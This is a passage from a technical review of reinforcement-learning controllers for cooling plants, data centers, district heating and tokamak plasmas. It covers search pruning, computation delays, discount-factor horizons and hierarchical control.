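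These are a vendor's claims, and RLCore doesn't explain how it made the comparison. The 13 percent is also below the range in the announcement. Even if the saving is real, continual learning may contribute little to it. A program that adjusts the dose every few minutes can do better than operators who react after 12 hours, whether or not its weights ever change. Running a frozen copy of the program on a parallel filter line would separate the effect of frequent adjustment from that of continual learning. RLCore's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* compares two of the plant's parallel lines and reports a 25 percent gain in how easily water passes through the membrane over ten months. But that comparison is hard to interpret because another agent was running the baseline line until September.

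### Preparing for new conditions in advance

Operators know about some changes in advance. In a data center, for example, they know when new servers will arrive and when a tenant's contract will require a different temperature. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to prepare policies ahead of time. It describes each situation with two sets of numbers, one for the heat load from the installed servers and one for the limits on temperature or humidity. A language model writes a single reward formula with the limits as adjustable parameters, and DCoPilot then trains separate RL policies in a simulator for many combinations of load and limits.

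The team trains a hypernetwork on the recorded behavior of those policies. A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Given the numbers for a new situation, this one produces a complete policy at once, with no trials on the plant.

Li and colleagues tested DCoPilot only in simulation. In a 40-day run, they changed the temperature limits on day 14 and the number of servers on day 28. DCoPilot's average violation stayed below 0.1°C throughout. A conventional RL controller took about ten days to relearn after each change and had spikes of up to 4°C.

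The contrast is partly due to the test's design, since the conventional controller had to learn during operation while DCoPilot had trained beforehand. DCoPilot took about eight minutes on four graphics processors to train policies for eight situations. An operator with the same simulator and some notice could presumably retrain an ordinary policy before switching on the new servers. DCoPilot's advantage would then be convenience, which may still matter where conditions change often.

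One simpler method, classical PID controllers written by a language model, was not far behind DCoPilot. Its average temperature violations were 0.05 to 0.36°C across the five groups of tasks, against 0.01 to 0.19°C for DCoPilot. In the simplest group, DCoPilot also used less energy, with a ratio of total to computing energy of 1.63 against 1.75 for the PID controllers.

The method works only within the range of conditions it was trained on, and only for changes that the numbers it uses to describe the plant can capture. These can include added servers, but not a new cooling unit or a different pipe layout. Li and colleagues warn that noisy sensors and effects missing from the simulator could also make the method perform poorly on a real site. A drifting thermometer is particularly bad because nobody knows there is a change to describe.

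*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy that doesn't need a description of the building. It uses domain randomization, which varies the simulated building's properties from run to run, and gives the policy a memory of recent readings and actions. If a room warms more slowly than expected after the heating comes on, the policy can infer that this building loses heat faster and adjust without changing its weights. In principle, the policy could also use this memory to detect a miscalibrated sensor, but only if its training runs had included inaccurate sensors.

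## How can it decide in time?

Even an up-to-date controller is useful only if it chooses settings while the readings it used still describe the plant. Luo and colleagues gave BCOOLER one minute of each five-minute step to search for its next settings, but a full search could take far longer.

### Counting the combinations

At one site, seven of the 12 settings were continuous: three chiller temperatures, the cooling tower temperature, the condenser water flow, the pressure difference in the chilled water loop, and the chilled water temperature during free cooling. The other five were whole numbers. The plant could run zero to three chillers in each of its two cooling modes, which gives four options each, and one to three towers, condenser pumps and chilled water pumps, which gives three options each. If the program tries four values of each continuous setting, the total is

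4⁷ × (4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4) = 16,384 × 432 ≈ 7.1 million

Luo and colleagues put the figure at around 10 million. Four evenly spaced values between 40 and 52°F would be 4°F apart, which is a coarse grid. Eight values of each setting would give about 906 million combinations, 128 times as many as four values would.

Each candidate needs an evaluation by all ten networks in the ensemble. Judging by the layer sizes, one evaluation takes roughly 0.8 million multiplications. The table shows how long the evaluations would take, assuming for illustration a computer that does a trillion multiplications per second.

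| Candidates | Network evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 million | 0.8 seconds |
| 7.1 million | 71 million | 1 minute |
| 906 million | 9.1 billion | 2 hours |

The program also has to generate the combinations and check them against the limits on the settings within the same minute. Hand-written rules chose the number of chillers separately, so the search was smaller than these totals. Fixing the number of compressor-driven chillers cuts 7.1 million combinations to about 1.8 million, which is still a lot to generate and check every five minutes.

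### How BCOOLER prunes the search

The program first picks a few values for each continuous setting by randomly changing the current value. It draws the size of each change from a log-uniform distribution, which favors small changes. If a chiller's setpoint is 46°F, the smallest step is 0.5°F and the largest allowed change is 4°F (all invented numbers), a third of the draws would change the setpoint by 0.5 to 1°F, a third by 1 to 2°F, and a third by 2 to 4°F. A uniform distribution would put 57 percent of the changes between 2 and 4°F and 14 percent between 0.5 and 1°F. Four log-uniform draws might give setpoints of 45, 45.5, 46.5 and 49°F, which allows both fine adjustment and an occasional big move.

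The program then builds the combinations one setting at a time and checks the relevant limits before adding the next setting. In another invented example, each condenser pump must carry between 700 and 1,800 gallons a minute, and the sampled flows are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000. One, two or three pumps can run, which gives 12 pairs of flow and pump count, but only five satisfy the limit. For instance, 5,000 gallons a minute needs all three pumps. Each rejected pair would have led to about 590,000 full combinations, so rejecting seven pairs saves the program from generating about 4.1 million candidates.

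In practice, the limits left around 100,000 candidates. If more than that remain, the program keeps each one with probability

min(1, 100,000 / N)

where N is the number that would exist without the cap. With 250,000 valid combinations, each has a 40 percent chance of staying. The cap gives the next stage a predictable amount of work, however loose the limits happen to be. The ten networks then make up to a million evaluations, and the program discards risky candidates and ranks the rest.

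### What pruning can miss

Pruning makes it harder to find a good operating point that is far from the current one. In the chiller example, each draw has a one-in-six chance of being an increase of at least 2°F, so four draws include one about 52 percent of the time. If the best point required equally large moves in particular directions for all seven continuous settings, a suitable combination would appear in about 1 percent of steps, or roughly once every eight hours. The program can usually get there in stages, as long as each stage looks better than staying put. If an intermediate stage looks worse, the program will probably stay where it is unless an exploratory step moves it.

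The random cap is less of a concern. If a million combinations were valid, the cap would discard 90 percent of them, probably including the best. But the best one left would rank about tenth on average, and the top ten are likely to be about equally good.

Sometimes no candidates remain. Luo and colleagues traced several such cases to conflicting limits, and in those cases the rule-based controller took over. Random sampling could in principle also leave no candidates if a limit allows only a narrow band of flows, because all four sampled flows may fall outside it.

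Nobody knows how much energy a fuller search would have saved. Engineers could partly answer this without testing on the plant, by running the same networks on recorded readings with ten or a hundred times as many candidates and seeing how much lower the predicted energy gets.

Faster hardware helps with 12 settings, but not with many more. Zhan and colleagues' server room has 22 settings, and four values of each would make about 17.6 trillion combinations. Their controller uses a policy network, even though the server room changes about as slowly as BCOOLER's plant.

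### Plants that need an answer in milliseconds

Controllers on fusion machines have far less time to act. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma inside a doughnut-shaped vessel. A vertically stretched plasma holds its heat better but is unstable, so a small drift up or down grows exponentially unless the magnetic coils correct it.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center ran on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. In the most stretched plasma, drift grew at a rate of 1.4 kHz, so an uncorrected 1 mm error would become about 4 mm within a millisecond. The controller set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. Signal processing and logging took half of each 100-microsecond cycle, leaving 50 microseconds for the network.

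The team trained a policy network and a critic in a simulator. The policy had about 266,000 weights, few enough to run from the processor's fast cache memory. The team compiled it into a program without unnecessary calculations and checked the timing of every version before using it. The critic could be larger because it ran only during training, when there was no deadline. It had about 718,000 weights and a memory of earlier readings. When the team limited the critic to the policy's size and design, the policy learned notably less well. A critic with 3.4 million weights but no memory didn't match the original either.

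Two studies from 2026 describe learned controllers on EXL-50U, a compact spherical tokamak in China. *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that controls the plasma's current and position once every millisecond. The policy takes in the errors in current, radial position and vertical position, and outputs six voltages. It has two hidden layers of 32 units, so a decision takes about 1,300 multiplications, compared with about 800 billion for a full BCOOLER search.

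The network took 0.056 ms on average to compute its output, and 0.413 ms in the slowest case. The slowest case matters most because the plasma keeps moving while the voltage is late. The network's small amount of arithmetic should take well under a microsecond, so most of the average time is probably the overhead of starting a calculation on the hardware. The controller also needs a timely estimate of the plasma's position, which sensors can't measure directly. The machine's usual reconstruction software is too slow for a one-millisecond cycle, so the team replaced it with a short formula that combines four magnetic readings.

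In one run, the policy took over from the PID controllers at 300 ms and held the plasma steady for 650 ms. Guo and colleagues compared 300 ms of this run with the same period of a similar run under PID control. The average radial error was 0.5 cm with the policy and 1.6 cm with PID. The average current error was about 6 kA for both, on a target of 500 kA, but the largest was 32 kA with the policy and 19 kA with PID. The evidence for better radial control is limited to one run of each kind. The team reports a 41 percent reduction in squared radial error in the text, but the table implies 83 percent.

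Guo and colleagues judged their policy too slow for the fastest job, stabilizing the plasma vertically, so they left it to PID controllers. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, gave that job to a learned policy. Improving it mattered because 95 of 251 recent runs had ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical drift caused 77 percent of those disruptions.

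Xing and colleagues' policy has four layers of 256 units and sets a single voltage. They trained it in a simulator that advances in steps of 0.1 ms, and their simulated comparisons included a 1 ms measurement delay. The policy then controlled the real plasma in more than ten runs. In seven of them, the team compared 100 ms of PID control with the next 100 ms under the policy. Position errors were typically 1 to 5 mm with both, but the policy used less coil voltage in all seven. The policy always came second, so changes in the plasma could explain part of the difference, though the two periods were close together and the result was consistent. In one run, control got worse when the plasma current began to fall, which the team attributes to a mismatch with the model used in training.

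This policy needs about 150 times as much arithmetic as Guo and colleagues' policy, yet only the smaller one was too slow for vertical control, so network size can't explain the difference. The teams may have used different hardware or software, but Xing and colleagues don't report how long their network takes to run on the machine.

Other fusion tasks allow more time. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) estimates that controlling disruptions in ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, allows a cycle of about 15 ms, with about 5 ms for the network. The network gets the time left over from the other stages, so faster sensors or communications would also allow a larger model.

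### Why train a small network instead of searching?

In 50 microseconds, the computer assumed in the earlier table could evaluate networks of BCOOLER's size about 60 times, enough to compare six candidates if ten networks score each one. A tokamak controller therefore does its searching before the experiment. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 simulators in parallel, generally for one to three days, to train a policy. Guo and colleagues' simpler simulator completed a million steps in 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card.

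A policy network also does the same arithmetic for every reading, so its timing is easier to guarantee. Search time depends on how many combinations satisfy the limits, which is why BCOOLER needed a cap.

The main drawback is that the policy has to learn good behavior in advance, including how to stay within its limits. Training in advance suits tokamaks better than chiller plants because physicists have good equations for how coils move a plasma, while BCOOLER's team had no accurate simulator. BCOOLER had a minute to spare, so learning from the plant and searching for actions live was a reasonable choice.

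### The plant moves while the controller computes

In a standard Markov decision process, the plant's state doesn't change while the program chooses an action. A real plant keeps running under the old settings during the calculation, so the new settings take effect in a state the program hasn't observed.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues distinguish two effects of slow computation. With latency, the plant responds now to an action the program chose n steps ago. With limited throughput, the program produces a new action only every k steps, and the plant repeats the old one in between. In their simulations, a four-legged robot coped with repeated actions better than a walking figure or a balanced pole, even though it had more joints. How well a system tolerates slow decisions therefore depends on how it moves as well as on how complicated it is.

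Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, build the delay into the mathematics. Their program has exactly one step to choose its next action. During that step, the plant follows the action already under way, so the state has to include both the readings s and that action a:

P(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor describes how the plant moves under the current action, and the second is the policy, which chooses the next action. The policy needs the current action as an input because the readings alone can be ambiguous. If a plasma is 2 mm too high and the coils are already pushing it down hard, the next voltage should probably be weaker than if the coils were idle.

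This is equivalent to an ordinary problem with a delay of one step. An ordinary RL program can still learn it, but more slowly, because a new action changes neither the immediate reward nor the next state, and the program needs two updates to learn an effect that would otherwise take one. Ramstedt and Pal confirmed this on simulated robots, where Soft Actor-Critic, a leading algorithm at the time, did worse under real-time conditions. Their own version, which has the one-step delay built in, learned faster and earned higher rewards. On four of six tasks it also beat Soft Actor-Critic running without the real-time constraint. They suspect this last result came from merging the actor and critic into one network, so not all of the gain is evidence for building in the delay.

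Degrave and colleagues handled the delay by including it in training. At each simulated step, the policy received the readings from the previous step, and the simulator also modelled delays in the sensors and power supplies. The policy therefore learned to control a plasma that had changed since the readings were taken.

The delay probably had little effect on BCOOLER. If the old settings stayed in force for a full minute, they would cover one of the 15 minutes over which the networks predict energy use. A change that saves 20 kW would then appear in the records to save about 18.7 kW, and the networks would learn this slightly smaller saving. Delays that varied from step to step would add noise, but not much on a plant whose temperatures take minutes to respond.

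With longer delays, the learning program needs to know more than the latest action. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) studies robots whose large networks take several steps to produce an action. The program receives the old readings and every action already committed since then, so it can estimate where the robot will be when the new action starts. *RT-HCP* (2025) points out that this kind of remedy works only when actions arrive late but still arrive at every step, as with a slow communication link. If each calculation takes several steps, the program also produces fewer actions, and extra inputs can't make up for the missing ones.

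### Running several calculations at once

One way to fill the gaps is to start a new calculation before the last one finishes. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, analyze this by splitting a controller's regret into three parts. Regret is the reward lost compared with an ideal controller that acts at every step:

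regret = learning + inaction + delay

The learning part comes from exploring and from not yet knowing the best actions. The inaction part comes from steps on which the program has no new action ready and the plant follows some default, such as keeping the last setting. In the worst case, inaction over a time τ grows in proportion to

(τ / τ_I) × (τ_I − τ_M) / τ_M

where τ_I is the time between the program's actions and τ_M is the length of one plant step. The first factor counts the actions and the second counts the steps missed for each one. For example, if the plant moves in steps of 1 ms and the network takes 10 ms, the program acts 100 times a second and misses nine steps each time, for a total of 900 of every 1,000 steps. More training doesn't help, because the missed steps come from the speed of the network.

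Ten copies of the network, started 1 ms apart, would produce an action every millisecond, even though each copy still takes 10 ms. If the copies all started together, they would all finish together, and the plant could use only one of their actions. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the calculation time, so a network that took 100 ms would need 100.

Each action would still rely on readings that are 10 ms old, which is where the delay part comes in. For each action, the worst-case bound is proportional to

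1 − pⁿ

where n is the number of plant steps during the calculation. To find p, take the most likely next state for each situation and action, and use the lowest of those probabilities. If the plant is fully predictable, p is 1 and delay costs nothing. With n = 10, the expression is about 0.10 when p is 0.99 and 0.65 when p is 0.9. Extra copies can't reduce this part, because they don't make any single calculation faster.

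Riemer and colleagues tested the method on video games that kept running while the program computed. In Tetris, programs that computed one action at a time did no better than random play once their networks had a million weights or more, while staggered programs kept scoring well with much larger networks. The Atari results fit the theory. Programs beat human scores in Krull, which is fairly predictable, despite long delays, but delay made human-level play very hard to maintain in Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably. Riemer and colleagues gave each copy its own processor core and left the problem of sharing limited hardware to later work.

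Staggering copies of a network helps little on an unstable plasma. If the network took 5 ms to run, 50 copies could still supply a new voltage every 0.1 ms, but at TCV's fastest growth rate, a position error would grow about 1,100-fold in those 5 ms. The growth is predictable, so the network could in principle allow for it, but any measurement error would grow by the same factor. This is a good reason to use a small, fast network there, even if a larger one would make better decisions.

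Inaction does much less harm on a cooling plant than the worst-case formula suggests, because the plant holds its last setpoints by default while local controllers keep regulating. Delay also does little harm, because conditions change little within a minute. A cooling controller could therefore use much larger networks than BCOOLER's, provided it didn't have to run them on 100,000 candidates.

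## How does it handle effects that last minutes, hours or weeks?

Cooling plants respond slowly enough that a minute's delay is harmless, but this also makes some decisions hard to judge because their effects appear hours or weeks later. Luo and colleagues had to handle three timescales at BCOOLER's sites.

The pumps reach a new flow setpoint within about five minutes, and the effects of the old setpoint fade just as fast, so a network doesn't have to predict far ahead to keep the flow within its limits. The effects of changing the number of running chillers last longer. To limit wear, one constraint allowed chillers to turn on or off no more than once every two hours. Before shutting one down, a controller therefore has to predict whether the others can carry the load for the next two hours. The chillers' starting order could change only every few weeks, and each chiller's share of the running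 hours had to balance out over several weeks.

### Why no single horizon suits all three

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chiller can handle 500 tons and two are running at 1 p.m. with a load of 450 tons. A program that predicts only 15 minutes ahead will shut one down, because this saves 40 kW and the water stays cold enough. At 2 p.m. the load reaches 600 tons and the water warms past its limit, but the two-hour rule prevents a restart until 3 p.m.

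A two-hour horizon would avoid that mistake but make the fast settings harder to learn. If a change in condenser water temperature saves 20 kW for five minutes before the next decision replaces it, average power falls by 6.7 kW over 15 minutes but by only 0.8 kW over two hours. Ordinary changes in load and weather would easily hide a 0.8 kW drop.

Longer windows also yield fewer examples from data that is already scarce. A day of five-minute records contains 96 separate 15-minute windows but only 12 two-hour windows. A three-month test contains about four three-week windows, and because BCOOLER ran the plant on alternate days, each window would have included decisions by both BCOOLER and the old rules. Luo and colleagues add that predictions over different horizons may need different inputs.

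### Rules for the slow decisions

To handle effects on different timescales, BCOOLER used a two-level controller in its live tests. Hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run, based on the current readings. The team wrote these rules from expert knowledge of how many chillers were safe to run and an analysis of the plant's history. The learned part received the number of chillers and the readings, then searched over the remaining settings using networks that predicted 15 minutes ahead. BCOOLER did not control the order in which chillers started, because its timescale was too different from those of the other decisions.

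The split prevents optimizing the number of chillers together with the other settings. The table shows how this could waste energy, using invented numbers for the plant's total power at one load.

| Chillers running | With the plant's usual settings (kW) | With the best settings (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 520 | 470 |
| Two | 510 | 490 |

Rules written from the plant's history would choose two chillers, because two used less power under the old settings. The learned part would then bring the plant down to 490 kW, while a program that chose everything together would reach 470 kW. This effect is plausible on a real plant, since BCOOLER often set the condenser water colder than the old rules did, and colder water makes each chiller more efficient. That could change the load at which running a second chiller saves power.

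The rules also don't improve with experience. The networks retrained every day, but the same rules still set the number of chillers, so in the new records that number probably followed the load much as it had before. That would make it hard for the networks to learn what a different number would do.

Leaving out the start order probably did less harm, because the chillers had to share the running hours anyway. A controller could have gained only by choosing when each machine ran, for example by saving the most efficient one for the hottest weeks.

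### How far ahead does a discount factor look?

BCOOLER could ignore most of the future because its plant had little way to store cooling, but the Darmstadt heating network can store heat in its tanks for hours. Its RL program used a discount factor, which gives a reward k steps away a weight of γᵏ. The weights add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

This sum roughly measures how many steps ahead the program looks. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and the reward at the hundredth step has a weight of about 0.37.

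The Darmstadt controller acted every 180 seconds, so a day had 480 steps. The table converts four discount factors into hours at that rate and shows how much weight each one gives to later rewards.

| Discount factor | Steps ahead | Time ahead | Weight after 6 hours | Weight after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 hour | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 hours | 0.30 | 0.008 |
| 0.998 | 500 | 25 hours | 0.79 | 0.38 |
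| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 7 days | 0.96 | 0.87 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a euro saved tomorrow is worth less than a cent today. The discount factor needs to be about 0.998 to account for the daily price cycle and about 0.9997 to account for the difference between weekdays and weekends.

Suppose running a combined heat and power unit now costs €10 in gas and produces electricity worth €8. The heat goes into a tank, and eight hours later it saves €4 of gas in the boiler. These numbers are also invented. Before discounting, the plan earns €2 overall. Eight hours is 160 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the later saving counts for only €0.80 and the program rejects the plan. With a factor of 0.998 it counts for €2.90, and the program accepts the plan.

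The same discount factor covers more time if the controller acts less often. With ten-minute steps, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of almost 17 hours. Lademann and colleagues point out that frequent decisions lengthen the planning horizon and can make the problem harder. A ten-minute interval would have left the Darmstadt program with 144 steps a day, but made it slower to respond to sudden changes in heat demand.

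Raising the discount factor has drawbacks too. Demand forecasts become less reliable further ahead, which Lademann and colleagues give as a reason to emphasize immediate rewards. A higher discount factor also increases the damage an inaccurate simulator can do. In the error bound that Zhang and colleagues use for digital twins, raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.998 multiplies the largest possible gap between simulator and plant by 25.

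### Why the Darmstadt controller missed the cheap hours

The Darmstadt controller constantly charged and discharged its storage tank but did not exploit changing electricity prices, although the tank was there partly for that purpose. Lademann and colleagues offer three explanations that they think are connected.

The controller received energy prices as an input but no forecasts of prices or demand. The published list of inputs doesn't include the time of day either, so the policy could not easily learn that prices tend to rise in the evening. The factory's tariff follows the day-ahead market, which publishes its prices the day before, so accurate price forecasts would have been easy to supply. The designers left forecasts out to reflect the limited information available at most industrial sites.

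The second explanation is that, if the penalties for cold water are large, the money saved by shifting production may be too small a part of the reward to affect what the program learns. A policy that steadies the tank avoids those penalties within minutes, while the savings arrive hours later.

The last is the discount factor, which Lademann and colleagues think gave too little weight to future rewards. They don't report its value. The program's designers tried different values while searching over training settings and compared the resulting policies by total undiscounted reward. This is a sensible method, but it can only find the best of the policies that training produced. If none of those policies had forecasts, a longer horizon may have brought little benefit, leaving no basis for the search to favor one.

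The team didn't test the explanations separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most. The practice runs were long enough, at seven simulated days (3,360 steps).

Jacobs, Ghane and colleagues (2025) give some evidence in *Improving the learning process of deep reinforcement learning agents* that a controller can learn to use prices when these obstacles are smaller. They simulated heating systems for a Belgian building with 24 apartments. Every ten minutes, the controller chose the temperature of the water supplied to the apartments, using the hourly electricity prices for the next 12 hours as one of its inputs. It learned with PPO, the same method as in Darmstadt.

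Jacobs and colleagues compared four training methods. Their proposed method starts with a discount factor of 0.8, which looks 50 minutes ahead at ten-minute steps, and raises it to 0.99 in five stages. As the discount factor rises, the method lowers the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network. The program can then learn the immediate effects of its actions before the delayed ones.

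In the simplest of the three heating systems, this program spent €331 over a test month, compared with €346 for one trained with a fixed discount factor of 0.99. It also kept rooms closer to the desired temperature. It used 7 percent more primary energy, so the saving must have come from timing. The program tended to raise the water temperature while electricity was cheap and lower it while electricity was expensive.

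Such training also proved delicate. When the team raised the discount factor without reducing the learning rate, the program left the same apartments far too cold. Jacobs and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which higher discount factors could bring higher rewards but made training less stable. In the system with the most storage, the staged program had the best overall score because it kept the hot water warm enough much more of the time, but it cost about 30 percent more to run than the program with the fixed discount factor.

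Model predictive control needs no discount factor because it uses forecasts to plan over an explicit period. The benchmarking data that Lademann and colleagues released could show whether planning ahead helped such a controller time its heat production better on the Darmstadt network.

### Learning the slow decisions too

BCOOLER's two-level design and the Darmstadt controller both ran on real equipment. The evidence for more ambitious learned designs comes from simulation, apart from some work on robots.

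Several members of the BCOOLER team worked on a version in which both levels learn. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a plant with two chillers. At each decision, a high-level program either changes which chillers are on or hands control to a low-level program, which adjusts the chillers' water temperatures for a period the high-level program chooses, from five minutes to four hours. The high-level program earns rewards for using little energy, running the right number of chillers and sharing the running time evenly between them. The low-level program's rewards depend on energy and building temperature.

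The team compared this design with a single program that made every decision at five-minute intervals. The single program received a slightly higher total reward because it switched the chillers on and off every five minutes, which balanced their running hours almost immediately. On a real plant, that would damage the machines. The two-level program ran one chiller for about four hours before switching to the other, so it received no reward for balance during the first four hours. It used 10 percent less energy than the single program and 17 percent less than a set of rules.

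This suggests that the structure of a controller can prevent bad behavior that is hard to rule out through rewards. Wong and colleagues had tried penalizing frequent switching, but the programs then failed to learn anything useful. When they let the high-level program act only once an hour, it sometimes turned off both chillers to save power and let the building get too warm, so a fixed timetable wasn't enough.

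The comparison with rules is weaker evidence. Those rules kept the chilled water at a constant 41°F, while the learned programs could vary it, whereas Trane had tuned BCOOLER's rivals for the live tests. The task was also easier than BCOOLER's because running one chiller was always right and the reward reflected this, so the program had to learn when to swap chillers but not how many to run. Each simulated run lasted 12 hours, which is too short to include balancing over weeks.

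The method might need too much data for a live plant. In the main experiment, the two-level program outperformed the others within the first 100,000 steps, but a plant would take almost a year to produce that many. When the team limited training to 28 simulated days, or about 8,000 steps, the program still combined few temperature violations, low energy use and long breaks between chiller starts better than the others. That makes it a reasonable candidate for a live test, but the team had not run it in a real facility at publication.

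### Fast computers and slow cooling

Data centers have a similar problem when one program controls both the computers and their cooling. Moving a job to another server changes the heat there almost at once, while the cooling system takes minutes to respond. *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) describes a control framework that uses one timescale for the computers and another for the cooling.

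For example, the program might assign jobs every ten seconds and change the airflow every five minutes. It could then judge each airflow setting by the energy use and temperatures over the whole five minutes. If it also changed the airflow every ten seconds, it would make each new choice before the effects of the last one had appeared.

DeepEE, a system from 2019, controls jobs and cooling together. According to *Job Scheduling in Datacenters using Constraint Controlled RL* (2022), it is meant to reduce the ratio of the building's total energy use to the computers' energy use while preventing servers from overheating and keeping the load balanced. These goals can conflict, and choosing their weights by hand takes a lot of time, even with control on two timescales.

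The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* credits this line of work with a two-timescale method for scheduling and airflow but lists no validation of the method outside simulation. The 2021 survey also describes a separate approach, in which one learned program schedules jobs and another controls cooling. This approach saved up to 15 percent of a large data center's energy in tests on recorded workloads. It also lets the manager of the computers and the manager of the building each use one of the programs without access to the other's equipment.

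*DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for scheduling work across several data centers, proposes adding more levels of control in future research. Programs inside each center would manage batteries and job queues over the next few minutes, below the program that distributes work among sites.

### Counting the long-run average

Another way to handle long delays is to drop the discount factor and maximize the average reward per step. This suits a plant that runs for years, since its owner cares about the yearly bill. If ρ is the policy's long-run average reward, the value function satisfies

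Q(s, a) = r − ρ + Q(s′, π(s′))

Here s′ is the next state. An action's value is the extra reward it brings compared with an average stretch of operation, however late that reward arrives. In the earlier example, the €4 of gas saved after eight hours would count in full.

Lademann and colleagues think this approach looks favorable for the Darmstadt network but is largely unexplored. One reason it has been little explored is that learning is harder to analyze without discounting. With γ = 0.99, adding 10 to every value raises the left side of the discounted equation by 10 and the right side by 9.9, so only one set of values can satisfy it. In the average-reward equation both sides rise by 10, so the solution isn't unique. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that the average-reward updates also lack contraction, the property that guarantees errors shrink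 with each update in the discounted case. Existing proofs therefore rely on extra assumptions or give weaker guarantees.

The theory of average-reward methods is improving. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) analyzes how much data one family of methods needs, but *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes many basic statistical questions about average rewards as open.

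A compromise keeps the discount factor but subtracts an estimate of the average reward at each step. If a plant costs €1 per step and γ = 0.998, its values will be around −€500, and a network would have to learn a €2 difference between two actions on top of that large number. Subtracting the average brings the values close to zero. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses this technique on simulated robots and a real one. Even so, performance declined on some tasks when the discount factor was large.

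Setting a fixed end date is simpler. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (2026) does this for a chiller with a storage unit, using hourly cooling demand and changing electricity prices. An hourly schedule has only 24 steps a day, which makes the delays much easier to learn. The program was trained on historical records and not run on a plant. Lademann and colleagues consider a fixed end unsuitable for equipment that never stops. If the calculation ends at midnight, for example, heat left in the tank has no value, and the program may learn to use it all by then.

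### A separate horizon for each prediction

BCOOLER's mathematics would have allowed a less drastic change, because a limit on a sensor reading can use a different time window from the 15 minutes used for energy. Each group of predictions already had its own branch of the network, so the team could have given flow a five-minute window and added a two-hour window for the supply temperature.

Before shutting down a chiller, the controller needs to know how warm the water will get with the remaining machines, and the two-hour prediction would estimate this. It would need examples of chillers being switched, but the two-hour rule allows at most 12 switches a day, and a real plant probably makes far fewer. The prediction would also depend on 23 later decisions by whichever controller produced the records. If the new controller could respond to warming water by speeding up the pumps, the predicted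 temperature might be too high, and the plant would keep running a chiller it didn't need.

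## How can one controller cover several operating modes?

In cold weather, some cooling plants can switch to free cooling, in which the towers cool the water with the compressors off. A learned controller may have to run the plant well in each operating mode and decide when to switch between them.

### Mechanical cooling and free cooling

Luo and colleagues call the usual mode, in which the compressors run, mechanical cooling. Free cooling works only if the towers can cool water below the temperature the building needs. If the building needs 46°F water, free cooling is impossible at a wet-bulb temperature of 60°F, but at 35°F there is an 11°F margin.

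The BCOOLER paper doesn't state which of the 12 settings belong to which mode, but their names suggest this division:

| Mode | Settings and ranges |
|---|---|
| Mechanical cooling only | Temperature of each of three chillers (40 to 52°F); number of chillers running with compressors (0 to 3) |
| Free cooling only | Chilled water temperature (42 to 52°F); number of chillers in free cooling (0 to 3) |
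| Both | Number of towers (1 to 3); tower water temperature (40 to 100°F); condenser water flow (700 to 5,400 gallons a minute); number of condenser pumps (1 to 3); pressure difference in the chilled water loop (12.5 to 20 psi); number of chilled water pumps (1 to 3) |

The lowest chilled water temperature is 40°F in one mode and 42°F in the other. The shared settings probably need different limits too, because compressor-driven chillers generally can't run with very cold condenser water, whereas free cooling depends on it.

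The same setting can also have a different effect in another mode. In the earlier invented tower-fan example, 80 percent speed was best because colder water saved compressor power. With the compressors off, there is no such saving, so the best speed is the slowest that keeps the chilled water cold enough. If 60 percent is enough, a controller that still chose 80 percent would waste about 12 kW.

Luo and colleagues count the decision to switch modes among BCOOLER's actions but list no separate action for it, so BCOOLER presumably switched modes by requesting zero chillers in one mode and at least one in the other. In the live tests, however, hand-written rules set the number of chillers. If those rules covered both modes, they also switched between them.

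BCOOLER's 15-minute horizon would make this decision hard, as it did the choice of how many chillers to run. Switching to free cooling can save power immediately but require a chiller restart an hour later, and the two-hour limit on chiller switching might not allow that restart.

Examples of free cooling were probably scarce too. One site's test ran from July 19 to November 1, 2021, when most places have few cold days.

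### What BCOOLER's masking does

BCOOLER always outputs all 12 settings, and the plant ignores those that don't apply in the current mode. During free cooling, for example, the program still outputs a temperature setting for each compressor-driven chiller, but it has no effect. Luo and colleagues call this "mode-specific action masking", although in most RL research action masking means removing the actions that don't apply before the program chooses.

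*Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) distinguishes masking, which filters actions before the controller chooses one, from shielding, which corrects a chosen action if it breaks a rule. BCOOLER's method also acts after the choice, so in that respect it is closer to shielding.

The method kept the software simple, because one set of networks with one input format served both modes. Luo and colleagues didn't measure its drawbacks, but the design suggests several possible ones.

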